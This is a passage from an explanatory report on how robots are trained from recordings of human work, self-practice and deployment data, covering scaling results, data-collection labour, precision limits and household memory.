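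## How much can be recorded from people at work, and what does more of it buy?

Companies can now record millions of hours of people's physical work, and robots trained on more of it generally perform better. But each improvement takes several times as much data as the last, and robots mostly get better at skills that appear often in the recordings. The recordings also miss part of the skill, and which part they miss depends on the recording method.

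### Three ways to record a skill

The main methods are teleoperation, hand-held or worn copies of a robot's gripper, and egocentric video from a worn camera. The equipment costs in this table come from *AoE* (2026) and *HumanScale* (2026).

| Method | Equipment per person | Largest collections | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | $20,000 to more than $50,000 | Tens of thousands of hours | How people use touch, and how fast they normally work |
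| Hand-held or worn gripper | $300 to $800 | About half a million hours | What people do with the rest of their fingers |
| Egocentric video | Nothing for existing video, over $2,000 with a headset or motion-capture gloves | A million hours or more | Force, and any contact hidden from the camera |

Teleoperation produces data that already fits the robot's body, because the robot records its own joints as it moves, but it is slow. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that teleoperation took two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, while one person wearing a camera recorded about 45 minutes in an hour. People also finish each task faster with their own hands, so the camera captured 214 demonstrations per person-hour, compared with 38 for teleoperation.

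Holson's complaint that teleoperators can't feel forces still applies. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that their demonstrations don't capture how people use contact. For example, someone looking for the end of a roll of tape runs a fingernail around it, which an operator with a joystick can't do.

Hand-held grippers restore some of the feeling. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface, a gripper with a camera. Its recordings have often been too imprecise to trust, but *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a more accurate version. Policies fine-tuned only on this version's recordings came within 3.1 percentage points of policies fine-tuned on teleoperation. *EgoLive* (2026) notes that these grippers usually suit only particular robots. Using a gripper also changes the skill, since someone who normally rolls a screw between a thumb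 and two fingers has to turn it another way.

Egocentric video captures natural hand movement, but software has to estimate where the fingers are. *UniWAM* (2026) treats these estimates as too imprecise to copy. It uses human video to train the parts of its model that interpret scenes and predict what happens next, but trains the part that chooses movements only on robot data. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that developers also ask for footage from the wrist, because a head camera can miss the moment when a hand touches something.

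### Who makes the recordings

NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a recording session at a textile factory in Karur, southern India. Three men handed out head cameras and smart glasses. Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month packing aprons, was wearing a camera for the third time. She learned from NPR's reporter that the footage was for training robots to do her job. Some Indian workers sign up for this and earn an hourly fee, but many others apparently have to record themselves without any explanation. Astha Kapoor, who co-founded an Indian institute that studies technology's effects on people, calls this exploitation.

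Keeping workers uninformed probably makes the data worse too. Xerox's technicians wrote useful tips for the Eureka database because they knew who would read them. A garment worker who doesn't know what the camera is for has no reason to mention that she checks a seam with her thumb, or to hold the seam where the camera can see it.

Objectways, a data company in Karur, also stages recordings. Young men with cameras on their heads use robot claws to screw lids on and off dozens of kinds of bottle, repeating the process about 100 times. In a mock kitchen, a woman films herself chopping onions. The company also pays Americans to film their own housework, because American homes contain different things. For example, one employee said plates are often steel in India and ceramic in America. A robot that had learned to grip steel plates hard might smash a ceramic one.

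Recording in more countries helps robots learn to handle plates, because millions of homes share the same kind, but it doesn't help them learn facts about a single home, such as which plate already has a crack. Video also doesn't record how hard people grip.

Other companies recruit the public. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, pays people to film tasks with a small camera worn on the head, chest or wrist. It told Shao that its network recorded over a million hours in its first month of testing and that it aims for more than 10 million by March 2027. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours over two years in the city of Suqian, according to Rest of World. Elsewhere in China, Gao Bo films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour. Because her flat is now spotless, much of her footage presumably shows her cleaning things that are already clean.

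China is also building centres where people teach robots full time. It had more than 70 by the end of June 2026, with over 40 more planned or under construction, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). At the largest, in Beijing, each robot has its own trainer. The centre's manager, quoted in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*, says that even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data. Fewer than 5% of the humanoids China shipped in the first half of the year can do practical work on a production line, which he blames on a shortage of real-world data. His centre supplies such data, so he has an interest in saying this.

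These centres produce short, planned recordings. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that one centre in Wuhan has 40 trainers and generates more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day. That is about 500 per trainer, or one a minute over an eight-hour shift, so most are probably single movements rather than whole jobs. Zhang Yufeng, who runs a robotics company, told Yicai Global that such facilities lack the complexity of real factories (*China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026). A centre without a crane, for example, cannot record how a foreman copes with one that starts slowly in the cold.

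### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots have far too little data to progress as fast as chatbots have. He quantified the shortage in an editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimated how much text language models learn from and calculated how long a person would take to read it, as he explained in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). The abstract of his talk *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* applies the same method to images.

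The arithmetic is easy to reproduce for text. Suppose a model learns from 13 trillion words, and a person reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

13 trillion words ÷ 240 words a minute ≈ 54 billion minutes ≈ 103,000 years

The robotics company Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of recorded physical work. A year has about 8,766 hours, so this amounts to

500,000 ÷ 8,766 ≈ 57 years

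of continuous experience, or less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure.

Goldberg argued that teleoperation would close the gap very slowly, because eight hours of work gives only eight hours of data. At 14 minutes of data per person-hour, two people each working an eight-hour shift would produce less than four hours. But people recording with cameras and hand-held grippers don't each need a robot. JD.com hopes to involve 600,000 people eventually. If each of them recorded 2,000 hours a year, together they would pass 100,000 years of footage in about nine months, though JD.com's target works out at only about 17 hours each.

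It isn't clear that reaching 100,000 years would matter, because an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects aren't comparable. An hour's reading is about 14,000 words, which take up less than 100 kilobytes. An hour of video can take up thousands of times as much space, although most of each frame repeats the one before. Work is also more repetitive than text. Kirubakaran, for example, may pack hundreds of nearly identical aprons in a day.

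A robot also may not need as much experience as a language model. Language models learn facts about almost every subject, and a robot that folds laundry doesn't need most of them. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of GEN-1's total, and can usually fold a shirt. But people spend those hours feeling objects and trying things for themselves, which a robot learning from someone else's recordings can't do. Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models because physical skills are more complex. He may be right, but reading time can't settle the question, and tests of robots trained on different amounts of data are better evidence.

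### From human hands to robot hands

Developers need to know whether a robot can use human video before they add more of it. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports that a robot trained on 30 minutes of human video averaged 92.5% success on four tasks, compared with 51.2% for a robot trained with a different learning method on 30 minutes of teleoperation. Five other methods of learning from human video reached only 1.9% to 45.0%, so the method accounted for much of the advantage.

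*EgoLoAF* (2026) makes a closer comparison between human video and teleoperation, using a humanoid that had to walk, squat and handle objects. The amount of training footage and the basic policy design were the same for both. The humanoid's average score was 73.1 after training on human video and 74.4 after training on teleoperation, and collecting the human video took one person instead of two. The version trained on human video also received extra information about how hands and objects should meet, so this doesn't show that the two kinds of data are equally useful on their own.

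These experiments used small amounts of video of the task itself. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large collection of video of other people's work would also help. The study used 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 6,015 tasks, with 11.5% of the hours from repair services. Software estimated the position of 21 points on each hand, and a program converted these into movements of a robot hand with 22 joints. A vision-language-action model then learned to predict the movements from the video and a written instruction.

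The researchers pretrained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They fine-tuned each one on the same robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and tested it on five tasks that included unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.71 out of 1. These scores include partial credit, so a robot earned 0.1 for grasping the bottle even if the cap stayed on. Each model had roughly ten trials per task, so the gain from each increase in hours is uncertain, but the overall rise is large.

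They also measured how well each model predicted people's hand movements in videos it had not seen. The error closely followed

E = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

where ln is the natural logarithm and D is the amount of video. Zheng and colleagues define D in hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 0.002, whether it adds 1,000 hours or 10,000. The line would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so it has to bend before then. JD.com and Memories.ai both plan collections larger than that.

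A little robot data makes the human video much more useful. In another test, Zheng and colleagues added a training stage that used 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of recordings of robots, doing similar tasks in front of matching cameras. The robot then needed only one robot demonstration of a new task and 100 human demonstrations per object. It succeeded 88% of the time at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing bottle caps. Models trained without the large video collection failed, as did models trained without the added stage.

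Fine detail in the recordings also matters. When the researchers removed the finger movements and kept only the wrist movements, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. So the robot learned a useful amount of tacit knowledge from estimated finger positions alone.

### Half a million hours

Generalist has trained on a much larger collection. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model from November 2025 that learned from 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. After fine-tuning, the model's error in predicting the next movement followed a power law:

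L(D) = (D₀ / D)^α

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, and D₀ and α are constants fitted to each group of tasks. Each doubling of the data shrinks the error by the same percentage, so the error approaches zero without reaching it. The company also found that data quality and diversity mattered more than volume. Models with a billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models six or seven times larger kept improving.

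GEN-1 followed in April 2026. It was pretrained on half a million hours of data from low-cost devices worn by people, with no robot data. Generalist then used about an hour of robot data for each task and published comparisons on three of the tasks.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
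| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 99% overstates what the recordings contributed. GEN-1 also had more computing power than GEN-0 and better training methods, including practice on the robot. The fairest test of pretraining compares GEN-0 with and without it, and in that comparison success rose from 19% to 64%. That is still a big effect, especially since the people in the recordings had different bodies from the robots.

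Generalist calls these tasks simple and says some others it tried fell short of 99%. The simple tasks are also the sort a robot repeats at one workstation. The robot folded more than 200 boxes in a row, for example, which is impressive reliability but little evidence of how it would cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Unfamiliar scenes

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, tested that more directly. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a scene should look a moment later, then works out which movements would produce that scene. The researchers tried it on 100 tasks, with 10 attempts at each and no fine-tuning. The rooms, lighting and individual objects were new to the model. They also tested a second robot that supplied less than 2% of the data in the final training stage.

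| Data in the final stage | Success on the main robot | Success on the rarer robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The robots had to get the local facts of each scene from their cameras, so the improvement was in general skill. But the researchers didn't exclude any kind of task from training, so the training data for a drawer-opening test might have included people opening many other drawers.

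The first column also understates the data, because all four models started from components that the researchers had already pretrained on 39,000 hours of video and 32,000 hours of robot movements. The researchers did not match computing power across the models either. Each model trained until it had gone through its data once or reached a time limit, so those with more data may also have had more training.

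The robots' success at each skill depended on how many hours of it had been recorded. The recordings included 824 hours of wiping, and the robots succeeded at it 76.7% of the time. Sweeping uses similar movements, but with only 65 hours recorded, they succeeded 3.3% of the time. Only 16 hours showed people using a zip, and neither robot managed it once in 240 attempts. Across 19 groups of skills, the correlation between hours and success was 0.80. According to the fitted curve, a skill with a 10% success rate would reach about 44% with ten times as many hours.

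Some of this correlation could arise because hard skills are rarer in the data. Closing a zip, for example, takes a precise pinch and a steady pull while the other arm holds the bag or garment. But difficulty doesn't easily explain the gap between wiping and sweeping, and straightening objects rose from 0% at 5,000 hours to 30% at 30,000. The results support treating coverage as a separate problem from quantity.

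The rarer robot is a partial exception. It flipped objects over in 20% of attempts after only 1.2 hours of recordings of that skill on its own body. It had probably learned most of what it needed from recordings made on other bodies.

### How many hours to reach 90%?

It is tempting to extend these results to a success rate that a customer might accept. Suppose success on the main robot keeps rising by a fixed number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in data. From 300 to 30,000 hours, the data grew by two factors of ten and success rose by 27.0 points:

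27.0 ÷ 2 = 13.5 points per tenfold increase

Getting from 44.1% to 90% takes another 45.9 points, or 3.4 such increases:

30,000 × 10^(45.9 ÷ 13.5) ≈ 75 million hours

The last step was steeper. From 5,000 to 30,000 hours, success rose by 16.8 points for a sixfold increase, which is equivalent to 21.6 points per tenfold increase:

30,000 × 10^(45.9 ÷ 21.6) ≈ 4 million hours

These answers differ by a factor of nearly 20, although both fit a line to the same four results, and neither is a forecast. The steeper last step may partly reflect extra training, since the researchers didn't match the computing power. A straight line also can't hold in the long run, because it eventually passes 100%. If the odds of success rose steadily instead, the same two calculations would give about 130 million and 11 million hours.

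Both estimates also assume that developers keep collecting the same mixture of data with the same methods. They could instead target the missing skills. If zips turned out to need about as much data as wiping, 800 more hours would be enough, far fewer than millions of hours of mixed data. Developers can also fine-tune a robot for its particular job, as Generalist did with an hour of data per task. But the last few skills may be so rare or delicate that the average stops rising well below 90%. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that there isn't enough evidence yet that teleoperation and egocentric video can produce robots that work in any environment.

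### The cost of precision

Extra recordings help much less when a task demands high precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robot arms to push a square peg into a square hole, varying the number of demonstrations and the clearance between peg and hole. With a clearance of 10 millimetres, doubling the demonstrations cut failures by about 39%. At 4 millimetres, it cut them by only about 12%.

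They found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the clearance, c is the tightest clearance the system can approach, and m and n are fitted constants. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows far faster still. For a 50% success rate, the fitted values are m = 8.59, n = 7.62 and c = 2.35 millimetres. Taking the logarithm to base 2, which makes the paper's fitted values agree with one another, gives these results:

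| Clearance | Demonstrations needed for 50% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | About 430 |
| 5 mm | About 1,900 |
| 4 mm | About 7,300 |
| 3 mm | About 1.9 million |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested only clearances from 4 to 10 millimetres. The formula implies that no number of demonstrations would be enough at clearances of 2.35 millimetres or less.

That limit depends on the whole system, not just the task. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, so the robot's view mattered as well as the number of examples. Touch sensing might also lower the limit, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

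Better demonstrations also lowered the limit. The original demonstrations came from a program that made two extra corrections at the mouth of the hole. It succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres, but it paired similar pictures with different movements, so the learner had no consistent movement to copy. A more direct program succeeded only about half the time. When the researchers kept only its successful attempts, the limit fell to 1.27 millimetres.

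This may be a problem for recording human experts, whose small corrections often have reasons that a camera can't see. The Russian physicist who kept adjusting the sapphire crystal for days would have been very hard to learn from. The experiments used only simulations, with programs instead of people giving the demonstrations, so the exact numbers may not apply to real workshops. But if the pattern holds there, a developer who wants a robot to fit tight parts may gain more from a better sensor or clearer demonstrations than from another million hours of video.

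## Can robots gather useful experience by themselves?

Recordings of people don't contain the robot's own mistakes, but robots can learn from those mistakes by practising. Practice has made robots much faster and more reliable at tasks they could already partly do. But people still have to demonstrate the task first, judge the results and rescue some of the attempts. There is little evidence so far that practice gives robots skills that nobody demonstrated.

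A robot practices in a loop. It attempts a task, someone scores the outcome, and a person takes over during some of the failures. Developers then retrain the policy on the attempts, scores and interventions, and let the robot try again.

### Why copying isn't enough

A robot trained only to copy people makes small mistakes, such as gripping a cup slightly off centre. Each mistake puts it in a position that the demonstrations rarely covered, where it is more likely to make a bigger one. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) blames these compounding errors for the fact that a robot can easily learn to succeed half the time by imitation, but not every time. Long tasks are unforgiving even if errors don't compound. If a task takes 50 movements and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake is only

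0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

The LucidSim robot dog avoided this problem by practising in a simulator, where a teacher policy labelled what it should have done at every moment. A physical robot making coffee usually has no such teacher. If developers trained it to copy all its own attempts, it would learn to repeat its mistakes, so they need a way to tell its good actions from its bad ones.

### How Recap works

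Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a method for doing this called Recap. They used it to train π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model, in five steps:

1. **Pretraining.** They train two networks on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks. One is the policy. The other is a value function, which estimates how close the robot is to finishing.
2. **Demonstrations.** They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as making an espresso.
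3. **Practice.** The robot attempts the task repeatedly. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when something goes wrong. People then label each attempt a success or a failure.
4. **Scoring.** They retrain the value function on everything collected so far and use it to mark each action positive or negative.
5. **Retraining.** They fine-tune the policy on all the data, failures included, and give it each action's mark as an extra input. When the robot later does the task, they set this input to positive, so it favours the kind of action that earned a positive mark.

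They can repeat the last three steps as often as they like.

The value function learns from a simple scoring rule. Every time step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty at the end. For an attempt that is going well, the value V is therefore minus the number of steps left. The robot takes 50 steps a second, and Recap judges an action by comparing the values one second apart:

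A = V(after) − V(before) − 50

A is called the advantage. Suppose a robot is about to pick up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee grounds, and the value function estimates that it has 3,000 steps to go. If the estimate a second later is 2,900, the robot has gained a second on what was expected:

A = −2,900 + 3,000 − 50 = 50

If it grips the portafilter at a bad angle, the estimate might rise to 3,500:

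A = −3,500 + 3,000 − 50 = −550

After a bad grip, the robot may not fail until it tries to fit the portafilter into the machine, perhaps half a minute later. But the value falls when the robot makes the bad grip, which identifies the grip as the mistake. Nobody has to notice or explain what was wrong with the angle.

Amin and colleagues usually set the cut-off for a positive mark so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive, instead of fixing it at zero. For folding T-shirts they allowed only about 10%, because the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy and they wanted it to copy only the quickest work. They always marked an expert's corrections positive, assuming that experts correct well.

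### What practice added

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput (the number of successful completions per hour). The table shows how the robots improved on policies already trained on demonstrations of the same task.

| Task | Practice attempts | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, with no corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
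| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

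These are large gains for little practice. Even if every T-shirt attempt ran to the 200-second limit, a round of 300 took less than 17 hours of robot time, spread over four robots. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings. Practice doesn't replace recordings, though, because π\*0.6 needed pretraining and demonstrations before it could make attempts worth learning from. Practice also didn't always help straight away, as throughput at box assembly fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

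The T-shirt result is the best evidence that a robot can improve without corrections. In another test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led the earlier policy to leave the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time. This result looks more impressive but is harder to interpret, because the paper's main text describes it as learning without any corrections, while the appendix lists 658 correction episodes alongside about 1,000 unaided ones.

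How the developers used the practice data also mattered. When Amin and colleagues applied two established reinforcement learning methods to the T-shirt data, both produced far lower throughput than Recap.

The finished policies could also work for long periods. One robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and another assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes at a factory that used them. A third made espresso drinks for 13 hours, according to the paper, or from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, according to the company's announcement. The controlled comparisons are better evidence than these demonstrations of how much practice helped.

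### Learning from poor attempts

Recap produces a specialist for each task. Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, learned from the specialists' practice as well as from ordinary demonstrations, videos of people and attempts that earlier models had made during testing. Many of those attempts were slow or clumsy. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* that a model trained on such a mixture in the usual way tends to average good and bad technique.

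The developers avoided this by labelling each attempt with its length, to the nearest 500 time steps, and a quality score from 1 to 5. Annotators also marked the stretches in which the robot was making a mistake, such as missing a grasp. π0.7 could then learn what a slow, clumsy attempt looks like without learning to reproduce it by default. When the robot is running, the developers ask for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a time faster than about 85% of the recorded attempts.

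π0.7 matched the Recap specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes without any fine-tuning for those tasks, and had higher throughput on the hardest laundry and the boxes. When Ai and colleagues left out either the autonomous attempts or the labels, performance fell on every one of these tasks, and throughput fell most.

A separate experiment tested labels on human demonstrations of folding. Ai and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the full set. Models trained with labels kept improving as lower-ranked demonstrations were added, while models trained without labels could get worse. Labelling therefore lets developers use data they would otherwise discard. This matters a lot for robots that collect their own data, because they will make many bad attempts.

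People still had to supply the quality scores and mistake labels. Only the length came from a clock.

### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

A robot can't practise a task until it can make a reasonable attempt, and normally someone has to teleoperate that particular robot to get it started. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could skip this step by having it try to fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, for which they had no laundry data. Most of their folding data came from a much smaller and lighter two-armed robot. The UR5e arms are heavy and slow to change direction, and their grippers are relatively imprecise.

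| | Success rate | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |
| Ten experienced operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The operators had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience, and were among the most experienced 2% at the company. They knew the smaller robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practising first.

With only 30 human attempts, the test could have missed a fairly large difference between the operators and the model. The operators also had to work through a robot that is hard to steer, though any of them could presumably have folded the shirt by hand. So the model matched experts who were using an awkward machine for the first time, which is still remarkable for a robot with no folding data of its own.

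π0.7 did not simply repeat the smaller robot's movements. People operating that robot usually tilt the gripper to trap the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped from directly above, which suits the longer arms. It also had help from a world model, which generated pictures of how the shirt and grippers should look a few seconds later. Performance was worse without these pictures. Generated data was useful here because the shirt was in plain view and the robot needed a general skill, not a hidden fact about the shirt.

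The model generally succeeded 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar combinations of tasks and robots, compared with more than 90% on many familiar tasks. That is too unreliable for most customers, but it is enough for a robot to start practising. A developer could let the UR5e fold shirts, score the results and retrain it, without first paying someone to steer it through hundreds of demonstrations. People can also coach the model in words, as they did when it loaded an air fryer.

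### Could customers pay for the data?

Practice in a laboratory costs money, so one proposal is to fund data collection by having robots do paid work, such as folding laundry for customers. Remote staff correct the robots' failures, and developers use the recordings to train a better model, which should attract more customers. Physical Intelligence suggests that autonomous experience may eventually become the largest source of robot data.

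In a year, 250 robots working 2,000 hours each would record half a million hours of data, as much as GEN-1's whole pretraining dataset.

Two companies have reported early results in Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026). Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses in the San Francisco Bay Area, and remote staff step in when necessary. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in pretraining, interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses across the United States, and including Ultra's data raised the number of items they packed per hour. Ultra says it is expanding towards hundreds of deployments. Both companies sell robots and wrote their own accounts, so they have an interest in reporting good results.

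One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Those 17 minutes are probably the most useful part of the recording, since they show what to do when the policy fails. A fleet of 200 such robots would produce about 58 hours of corrections per shift.

The roboticist Chris Paxton, in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, doubts that deployment data is worth as much as its supporters think. He argues that a robot needs a success rate between 97% and 99.9% to do useful work in most real settings. The easiest way to reach this is to narrow the job, for example by fixing the lighting and presenting the same part in the same position. But a robot doing a narrow job well mostly records itself repeating what it can already do, and the little that is new doesn't help it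 with the next job.

Useful failures also become rarer as the robot improves. If it succeeds 90.2% of the time, it fails about once in 10 attempts. At 98% it fails once in 50, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. Paxton gives the example of a Xiaomi robot that installs self-tapping nuts and took about four months to improve from 90.2% to 98%. When a robot does fail, a remote operator normally fixes the problem once and moves on, whereas someone collecting data on purpose could set up the same problem fifty different ways.

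Paxton also calculates how many situations a robot could face. A mobile robot with two arms needs about 18 numbers to describe its position, and each loose object adds six more, three for where it is and three for how it is turned. If each number can take 10 values, N objects give

10^(18 + 6N)

possible arrangements. One object gives 10²⁴, and five give 10⁴⁸, which is close to the number of atoms on Earth. This shows that no fleet could try everything, but it doesn't say much about how much data a robot needs. Most of the arrangements are useless or nearly identical, as Paxton partly acknowledges, and a policy that can pick up a cup in one spot usually doesn't need a new lesson for a spot a centimetre away.

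His argument is much stronger about learning new skills than about getting better at the same job. Weave's interventions halved and the Xiaomi robot's failure rate fell from 9.8% to 2%, both improvements a customer would value. But Weave and Ultra measured improvement only at their own tasks, so their results don't show that folding laundry helps a robot do anything else.

Other evidence supports Paxton on new skills. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of their robot data that covered the widest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. They tested both on short tasks for which they had collected no data. The version without the varied data did much worse, although both were trained on the same amount. AgiBot's robots tended to do best at the skills with the most recorded hours. Many more hours of one task, such as packing parcels, would probably not teach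 a robot a different skill, such as closing a zip.

Paxton makes an exception for homes, where the tasks and objects keep changing. Companies such as Weave and 1X can teleoperate a household robot when it gets stuck and record something new each time, although Paxton thinks this is a painfully slow way to collect data. He also makes an exception for driving, because that one task is valuable enough to justify collecting data almost endlessly. For everything else, he recommends hiring staff to invent new tasks for robots to try. He expects the problem to ease as more robots go into use and companies share their data.

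He also accepts that companies learn a lot about a trade once their robots are working in it. He thinks workers know how to handle things in ways that no blog post, video or chatbot captures, and that developers presumably learn these ways through deployment. So even narrow deployments may be a good source of the tacit knowledge in one job. They also keep a robot in one place long enough to record what changes there.

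### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind announced a new vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), describes DeepMind's trial of the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. One model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

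The companies called this a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long it took or how fast the line was moving. The rate is just below Paxton's range for useful work. If it applies to individual brackets, the robot got one in 25 wrong, and somebody would have to catch each mistake before it reached a car.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and lost only a little performance when it moved to the real line (Song Ziqiao 宋子乔, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). This suggests that developers can prepare a robot for much of a factory job outside the factory. It isn't evidence for the self-funding proposal, because neither report mentions anyone retraining the model on what it did in the factories. Sorting brackets into a fixed order is also the kind of narrow job that Paxton expects to produce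 little new data.

### What practice still needs from people

Robots can't yet practise for long without human help. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on people to label results, correct mistakes and reset the scene between attempts.

Repeated practice requires resetting the task, which is easy to overlook. After a robot folds a shirt, someone has to crumple it and put it back in the basket. A robot could learn to do this itself, but it can't remove the creases from a cardboard box or reverse the brewing of a coffee, so some practice uses up materials. Paid work avoids much of the problem, because the next order or load of laundry arrives anyway. But the customer then decides what the robot practises, which partly explains Paxton's complaint about variety.

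Success can be hard to judge automatically. A program can time an attempt, and a camera can probably tell whether a box is standing up, but whether a shirt is folded well enough is partly a matter of taste. In the Recap experiments, people rated several aspects of each attempt, and the researchers combined these ratings into a verdict of success or failure. The value function then used these verdicts to evaluate thousands of individual actions, so its standard of success came from the raters, who needed the same kind of judgement as Collins's baker. A robot that scored itself only by the clock might learn to fold quickly but badly.

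Experts also find it harder to give useful corrections as the robot improves. Amin and colleagues used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, partly because a robot nearly as fast as the expert who supplied its demonstrations is hard to correct. Taking control disrupts the attempt, and even experts do it inconsistently. Experts can stop a robot from dropping a portafilter, but they can't easily make its ordinary movements slightly smoother.

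Robots can't experiment freely, because unusual movements may break a mug, damage the robot's own fingers or injure someone nearby. Recap mostly avoids such damage by staying close to what the robot already does, and relies on small random variations in the policy and on human corrections to turn up anything new. This is sensible when the robot is handling hot coffee, but it restricts what the robot can discover. It would probably never try anything as odd as the visiting Russian's method of greasing a thread behind his ear.

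All of this affects the cost of an hour of practice, which includes wear on the robot, materials, repairs and the wages of whoever is watching. One person who can supervise ten robots costs a tenth as much per robot as one who has to watch each attempt, so reliable robots are cheaper to supervise. But they also fail less often. If an attempt costs c and the robot fails a fraction f of the time, finding one failure to learn from costs

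c ÷ f

on average. Going from 90% to 99% success makes each failure ten times as expensive to find, unless supervision and other costs fall just as fast. A paying customer can bring c down to zero or below, and this is the best argument for learning from deployments. But the customer is paying for the robot to succeed, and will want f to be as small as possible.

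## Can a robot learn the particulars of one place?

A robot gets better at folding shirts with practice, but it still has to learn which drawer a particular family keeps them in. A household robot needs three separate abilities: working in rooms it has never seen, learning the facts of those rooms, and noticing when those facts change. Robots are now fairly good at working in unfamiliar rooms. They have only begun to keep lasting records of a place, and researchers have hardly tested whether robots can keep those records up to date.

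Broad pretraining helps a robot work in a new kitchen, because a policy that has learned from enough kitchens can treat the new one as another variation. But to learn the facts of that particular kitchen, the robot needs somewhere to store them, such as a map or a set of dated notes that a language model can look up. It doesn't need to store facts it can sense afresh each time, like the friction and load that the robot dog estimated as it walked.

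To notice a change, the robot has to compare what it sees with what it expected, and then decide whether to believe its eyes. Suppose its notes put the knives in the top drawer, and there is a 5% chance that someone has since moved them. Suppose also that the robot overlooks knives in plain view 10% of the time. If it opens the drawer and sees no knives, the chance that they have moved is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 34%

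so it has more likely overlooked them, and it should look again. If it looks from another angle and still sees none, and the two looks are independent, the chance rises to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1²) ≈ 84%

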